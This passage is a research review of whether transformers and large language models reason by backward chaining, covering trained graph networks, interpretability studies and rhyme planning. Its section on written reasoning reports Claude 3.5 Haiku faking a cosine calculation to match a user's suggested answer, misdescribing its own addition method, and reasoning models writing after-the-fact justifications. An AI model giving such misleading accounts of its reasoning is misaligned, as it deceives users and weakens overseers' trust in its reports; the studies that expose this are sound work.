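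With 200,000 examples and chains of five nodes, accuracy rose to 100% for two, five and 20 chains, even when the models wrote the path directly, without an inserted node. With two chains of ten nodes, the accuracy of direct answers stayed at about 50%. It reached 91% when the models first wrote a later part of the path themselves, if the inserted parts had varied during training. So on the longer chains, the training hadn't taught the models to complete the climb in a single pass. They succeeded by writing down an intermediate result, as in a chain of thought.

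Diffusion language models start with a fully masked answer and can fill in its positions in any order. Trainin and colleagues trained one with nearly the same architecture as their left-to-right networks. It filled in the path from the goal to the root, although nothing in its training prescribed that order, and it needed far fewer examples than those networks on large graphs. On graphs with choices at both ends, it started in the middle and worked outwards.

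Diffusion models have this advantage because they write the easy nodes first. When both kinds of model had to predict only the first node, they needed similar numbers of examples, so diffusion models are no better when they have to trace the whole path from goal to root at once. The two kinds also needed similar numbers of examples when both learned to write the path from goal to root.

### When the graph is in the weights

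All of these networks receive a new graph with every question. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead used one huge, fixed path-star graph. The network learned the graph's edges, in both directions, from separate training examples, and each question contained only a goal. The network also trained on the complete paths to 75% of the goals and was tested on writing the paths to the rest.

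With next-token training, networks now reached high and in some cases perfect accuracy on unseen paths in graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and 10,000 chains. They could learn the first node even when the training answers contained no other node. A random guess among 10,000 chains would be right 0.01% of the time.

Under the exponential argument, the network should fail here, since the first node is several steps from the goal and training doesn't supervise the steps between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network doesn't need those steps. Nodes on the same chain develop similar vectors, so it can compare the goal's vector with those of the root's children and pick the closest. This pattern appeared even when the network trained only on individual edges. When the researchers froze the node vectors to prevent the pattern from forming, the networks failed to learn the task.

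Each name always refers to the same node, so a node's vector can store that node's place in the graph. In the original task, node 7 belongs to a different chain in every example. Its vector can't store which one, so the network has to work out the chain from the edge list each time.

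## Do large language models reason this way?

Almost every network in the previous sections either was trained only on graphs or had its weights set by hand. Drawing conclusions about large language models from these networks requires establishing four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights exist that carry out the procedure | A construction with a proof |
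| 2 | Training can reach such weights | A theorem about training, or training runs that succeed |
| 3 | A small trained network uses the procedure | Changes to its internal vectors that alter the output as predicted |
| 4 | A language model trained on text uses it | The same kind of changes inside the language model |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. In the task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, where the network has to name the last node of the right chain, a one-layer network can have weights that let it follow the chain in written steps. For a simplified transformer without softmax, rewarded only for a correct final answer, they prove that the network learns to do this efficiently if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. If such examples are too rare, the network's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

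Even if training can produce a procedure, a particular trained network may do something else. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent teaches a one-layer network to climb the tree when some of its matrices are fixed in advance. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a similar task. It also climbs, but on long paths its last two layers rely partly on the one-step lookahead, which no theorem about climbing predicts.

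An explanation of how small trained networks reason can be wrong for language models, even when both solve the same problem. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained three-layer transformers on a short logic problem and compared them with language models that solved it. The small networks were almost always right, but their parts had less clearly separated roles, and a probe could read a partial answer from them after the second layer. The language models made more mistakes, divided the work among separate groups of attention heads, and seemed to do little of that work before they reached the question.

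### A logic problem inside three language models

The same study provides the closest match so far between a language model and backward chaining. In one of its problems, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must determine whether C is true. After seeing four or six solved examples, it has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, which here is that A is true. To write even the first letter, it must find the rule that concludes C and then the fact that satisfies that rule.

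Hong and colleagues tested the openly available models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B got about 70% of the proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B got about 86% right on a harder version that also included "and".

To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues copied each problem and changed the question to ask about E instead of C. They then used activation patching on each head and measured how far the prediction moved towards the copy's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the important heads form four groups that act one after another.

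| Group | Layer of one typical head | Where that head mainly attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | The conclusion of the rule in question (over 85% of its attention) |
| Rule-moving | 23 | The variable in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 26 | The sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 30 | The variable to write first (about 80%) |

Backward chaining would solve the problem in this same order, from question to rule to fact to answer. The rule-locating heads also match on a rule's conclusion the way a deduction head matches on an edge's child.

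Two further tests support this account. When Hong and colleagues swapped the positions of the two rules and transferred only the heads' keys from that version, the keys of the rule-locating heads had the largest effect. In the second test, they let just 13 heads respond to the real question while all the others kept their outputs from the copy, and the model recovered 94% of its normal preference for the right answer. Leaving out any one of the four groups of heads cut the recovery to 17% or less.

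But this problem is too short to test whether the model repeats the same step in layer after layer, which is what made the six-layer network's climb interesting. The facts directly satisfy the relevant rule, so the model takes only one step back from the question.

The main comparison also can't detect what the model does before it reaches the question. Both versions are identical up to that point, so with a causal mask every head produces the same output there in both. Tests that swapped the facts' truth values pointed to the fact-processing heads. But the evidence that these models do little with the rules and facts before the question is still weaker than the evidence for what they do afterwards.

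Model size matters too. In Gemma-2-27B, several fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of passing their results to the decision heads, so the steps overlap more. This model also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". However, it was tested on the harder version of the problem, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### A study that found the opposite order

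In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found an order that looks more like forward chaining. Each problem states some facts, defines a variable by a logical expression such as "not A or not B", and asks for the variable's value, which the model has to give immediately. They covered 11 kinds of logical rule and four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families.

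Chen and colleagues replaced the vectors for the facts, the expression or the question with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the input.

This contradicts the earlier study less directly than it seems to. A head can retrieve a fact only after the network has built a usable vector for it, which happens in the early layers. Damaging the facts in those layers would therefore be harmful whichever way the model reasons. Chen and colleagues also found that middle layers go back to the facts to look up truth values, and that late layers still use them in two-step problems. Their problems may also need less selection, because the one-step version has no second rule for the model to eliminate.

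Both studies describe only successful reasoning. Chen and colleagues analyzed problems that a model got right in both an original and an altered version. These made up about 77% of the problems for Qwen3-14B but only 35% for Mistral-7B with the facts first. The models may work differently on the rest.

### From Dallas to Austin in one pass

Reasoning from facts learned in training is a different problem, because the input contains no list of rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model can reach the answer, Austin, in two steps by first identifying the state as Texas.

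Lindsey and colleagues trained a second set of components to imitate the model's MLPs using "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to one recognizable concept. They then traced which features affected which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model used an intermediate step that it never wrote down. It also had a shortcut that connected Dallas directly to Austin.

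This is multi-step reasoning within a single pass, but it isn't backward chaining. The question gives the starting point and the relations to follow but not the end point, so the model has no goal to work backward from. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show whether any head finds its target the way a deduction head does.

The sequence is less clear on longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two older open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four steps. They copied internal vectors into a different prompt and recorded which names the model then produced. On four-step questions that Llama 3 got right, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate name became readable only at layer 5.6, at the token for the question's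 subject.

If each step depended on the one before, the intermediate name should have appeared before the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They did not see the reversed order in two-step questions, which most earlier studies had used. A readable answer may be only an early guess that later layers check, so the result doesn't rule out step-by-step reasoning in those layers. But we can't assume that the order seen in two-step questions holds in longer ones.

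Storing facts in the weights creates another difficulty, which networks that read their edges from the input don't have. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. It learned every fact separately, but only some appeared in two-step training questions. The network could answer new two-step questions if it had already used the second fact in such a question, but accuracy stayed near chance if it knew that fact only on its own.

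The lower layers still found the intermediate item. But for facts learned singly, they had also found the final answer, so the upper layers had learned only to pass it on and could not look up the second fact. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the network answered all kinds of two-step question. In the tree task, every layer can attend to the same edge list, although each must still learn how to use it.

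### Planning a rhyme

A rhyme gives the model something closer to a goal, since it has to choose words that lead to a suitable last word. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for an unrelated word, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

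They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. More generally, they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Researchers call this influence of a later word on earlier ones "backward planning". It is a looser idea than backward chaining, in which a model steps from the goal to a condition for reaching it, and from there to another condition. In backward planning, the planned word only has to affect what comes before it.

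Later studies disagree about how common even this looser kind of planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They added a vector at one token near the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme and often the words before it. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had already made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that planning is universal among such models.

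*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found much less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. The largest model did plan in short phrases. Given a description of someone who handles financial records, it wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant", and suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. But in couplets, the models mostly worked out the rhyme near the end of the second line, by attending to the first.

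When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models often used it. But they did not adapt the words leading up to it, and those words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and in the largest model of each family the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. They then replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, and both models kept using the last word of the first line throughout.

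Much of the steering evidence from Maar and colleagues comes from changing the vector at that last word, where the sound of the rhyme is already part of the input. This is a little like changing the word itself, so it shows that the model uses the rhyme while it writes, but not that it has chosen a word in advance. Their test of the rewritten lines is better evidence of planning, and the location of the steering doesn't explain why its result differs from the Qwen-3 results.

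The best evidence for a plan stored at the line break comes from Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The much larger Llama model doesn't use such a plan there, so size alone can't explain the difference.

### The case for similar mechanisms

The best argument that the small networks tell us something about language models is that some of the same parts appear in both. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that pretrained language models have heads that copy from the previous token, as the first layer of their network does. Hong and colleagues found their four groups of heads in all three models they studied. Chen and colleagues studied four models and found heads that look up facts in each. Hanna and Ameisen report that the circuits for multi-step questions in a Gemma model with two billion weights look similar to those in Claude.

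Large language models may also have a counterpart to the register tokens, where the six-layer network stores partial paths. Lindsey and colleagues repeatedly found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks, and Chen and colleagues found it at the tokens that end a fact or an expression. These are useful places for a network that reads from left to right to store results, because the whole sentence is available by then. But nobody has shown that language models merge partial paths there.

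Written steps strengthen the argument because the network no longer has to trace a long path internally. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always name the last node of the right chain in a single step, however long the chains are. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. With written steps, one layer is enough. A language model that can reliably find one relevant rule could therefore follow a long chain by writing down each result and then finding the next rule. The one-step circuit that Hong and colleagues found would be enough for this if the model reused it at every written step.

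There is some evidence of such reuse. When Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B get to the rule in their written proof, they reuse the rule-locating heads, and they may use the decision heads several times. The proof is short and doesn't climb through many rules, but a longer climb would need this kind of repetition.

### The case against

In ordinary text, a model would have to work out what the edges are before an attention head could look up a parent. A text may state a rule in one paragraph and its exception in another, leave out a condition because every reader knows it, or call the same person by three different names. The studies of logic problems avoid this difficulty by using fixed templates, so they test the inputs that most resemble trees, where tree-like mechanisms are most likely to be found.

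Names cause problems even in tidy text, because the look-up in the constructions matches one vector with another, but language models often split a name into several tokens. If two names begin with the same token, a match on that token alone would find both. Hong and colleagues used single letters so that each variable would be one token, and Saparov and colleagues gave every word its own token when they turned their graphs into sentences.

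Language models do have ways to handle long names. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-8B that copy spans of several tokens in a logic problem written in English. This is based on attention patterns, which show where a head attends but not whether the answer depends on it. These heads suggest that the problem is solvable, but the paper doesn't show that a copied name then serves as the query for the next look-up.

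A more basic objection is that many procedures give the same answers. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a second set of weights for their task, with which the network usually steps backward from each node, sometimes steps forward, and almost never moves to the other chain. It can take arbitrarily many steps, but it nearly always ends at the right node and gets the same reward as the direct walk. They prove that training favors the direct walk, but no similar proof is known for language models trained on text.

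Addition shows that a large language model's procedure can be very different from the obvious one. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. The model combines the two results to get 95. When asked how it did this, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the 1. Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt that the model used the school method.

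### Does written reasoning show the internal order?

In Hong and colleagues' logic problem, the model writes its proof from the fact to the rule to the conclusion. But to choose the first word, its attention heads work from the question to the rule to the fact. The six-layer network similarly traces a path up from the goal, then writes it from the root down. Text that reads like forward chaining can therefore come from a backward computation.

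Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was misleading. A user asked it to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply the result by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. Instead, it divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The written steps appeared to lead from the cosine to the answer, but the model had worked backward from the suggestion. Suppressing the features for the suggested answer made 0.8 less likely, and changing the suggestion changed the reasoning to match. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

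Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, may also settle some choices before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting those vectors toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

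How much the written reasoning contributes to the answer depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models to yes-or-no questions, using each model's activations just before it began to write. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

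| Task | Probe score before writing | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

On tasks where written steps made no difference, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance. On logical deduction, the task closest to path-finding, the steps helped most and the probe did worst. This suggests the model works out part of the answer while it writes. Even on this task, when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of the previously correct answers changed.

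Pushing the model's state along the direction found by the probe also affected the answer. But the push continued at every token while the model was writing, so this test doesn't show that the state before writing had already determined the answer. In a reasoning model, the same push rarely changed the answer.

A model can also follow written reasoning that it doesn't need. On the anachronism task, replacing the reasoning with dots left most answers unchanged, but replacing it with incorrect reasoning reversed more than half of them in every model. So if editing a model's reasoning changes its answer, the text influences the answer, but the model may not have needed the text to find it.

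The one-layer climbing network performs only one look-up per pass, so it has to write its steps in the order it computes them. A language model with dozens of layers can perform several steps between one written word and the next, so readers can infer little from its text about the order in which it reached the answer.

### What became of the 2024 forecast

Saparov and colleagues predicted that neither standard training nor larger size alone would give future transformers robust search, but they did not account for the difference between the third and fourth claims in the table at the start of this section.

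*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested language models on graph problems with increasing lookahead, the measure of difficulty that Saparov and colleagues had introduced. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write long chains of thought, stayed accurate up to larger lookaheads than ordinary language models did, but beyond that their accuracy declined too.

Search accounts for only part of the decline, because the models also made mistakes on long chains, where every node leads to only one other. When the edges were listed in the order of the path, all the models were almost perfect, so the difficulty on these chains must lie in repeatedly finding the next edge in a shuffled list without a mistake. Even if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a path of 1,000 steps is right only about 37% of the time.

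More recent models still have trouble as graphs grow. The benchmark *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) hides questions about real-world graphs in very long inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three Google Gemini models scored 69% to 88% when the connected part of the graph had size 100, and 43% to 67% at size 250. GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models scored 63% to 66% on questions of depth 4 but 39% to 48% at depth 8.

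When asked whether one node can be reached from another, most models gave the same answer nearly every time at depths of 16 or more. Both GPT-5.6 models and the Qwen3.5 models almost always answered no, which did no better than guessing. A score near 50% on these yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't mean that a model found half of the paths. Because the inputs are long, it's also hard to tell whether a model searched poorly or failed to find the right edges. The results don't cover models released since.

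The prediction about standard training remains untested, because the models that improved most did not rely on it. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite R1 as an example of a model that learned detailed written reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. That success is compatible with what Saparov and colleagues wrote, since they had said other kinds of training might be necessary. Their broader pessimism looks less justified, because language models now answer many questions about graphs larger than the 41-node ones in the main 2024 experiment, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But the models' accuracy still falls steadily with size and depth, so they have not yet achieved the robust search that the forecast was about.

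These scores don't show how a model finds a path. It may have worked backward from the goal, merged sets of reachable nodes inside its layers, explored one branch after another in its written steps, or guessed from the names. If it can run code, it could solve every graph with a short search program, without its attention heads tracing a path. Failure doesn't reveal the method either, because a model with a working backward look-up could still lose its place on a long path.
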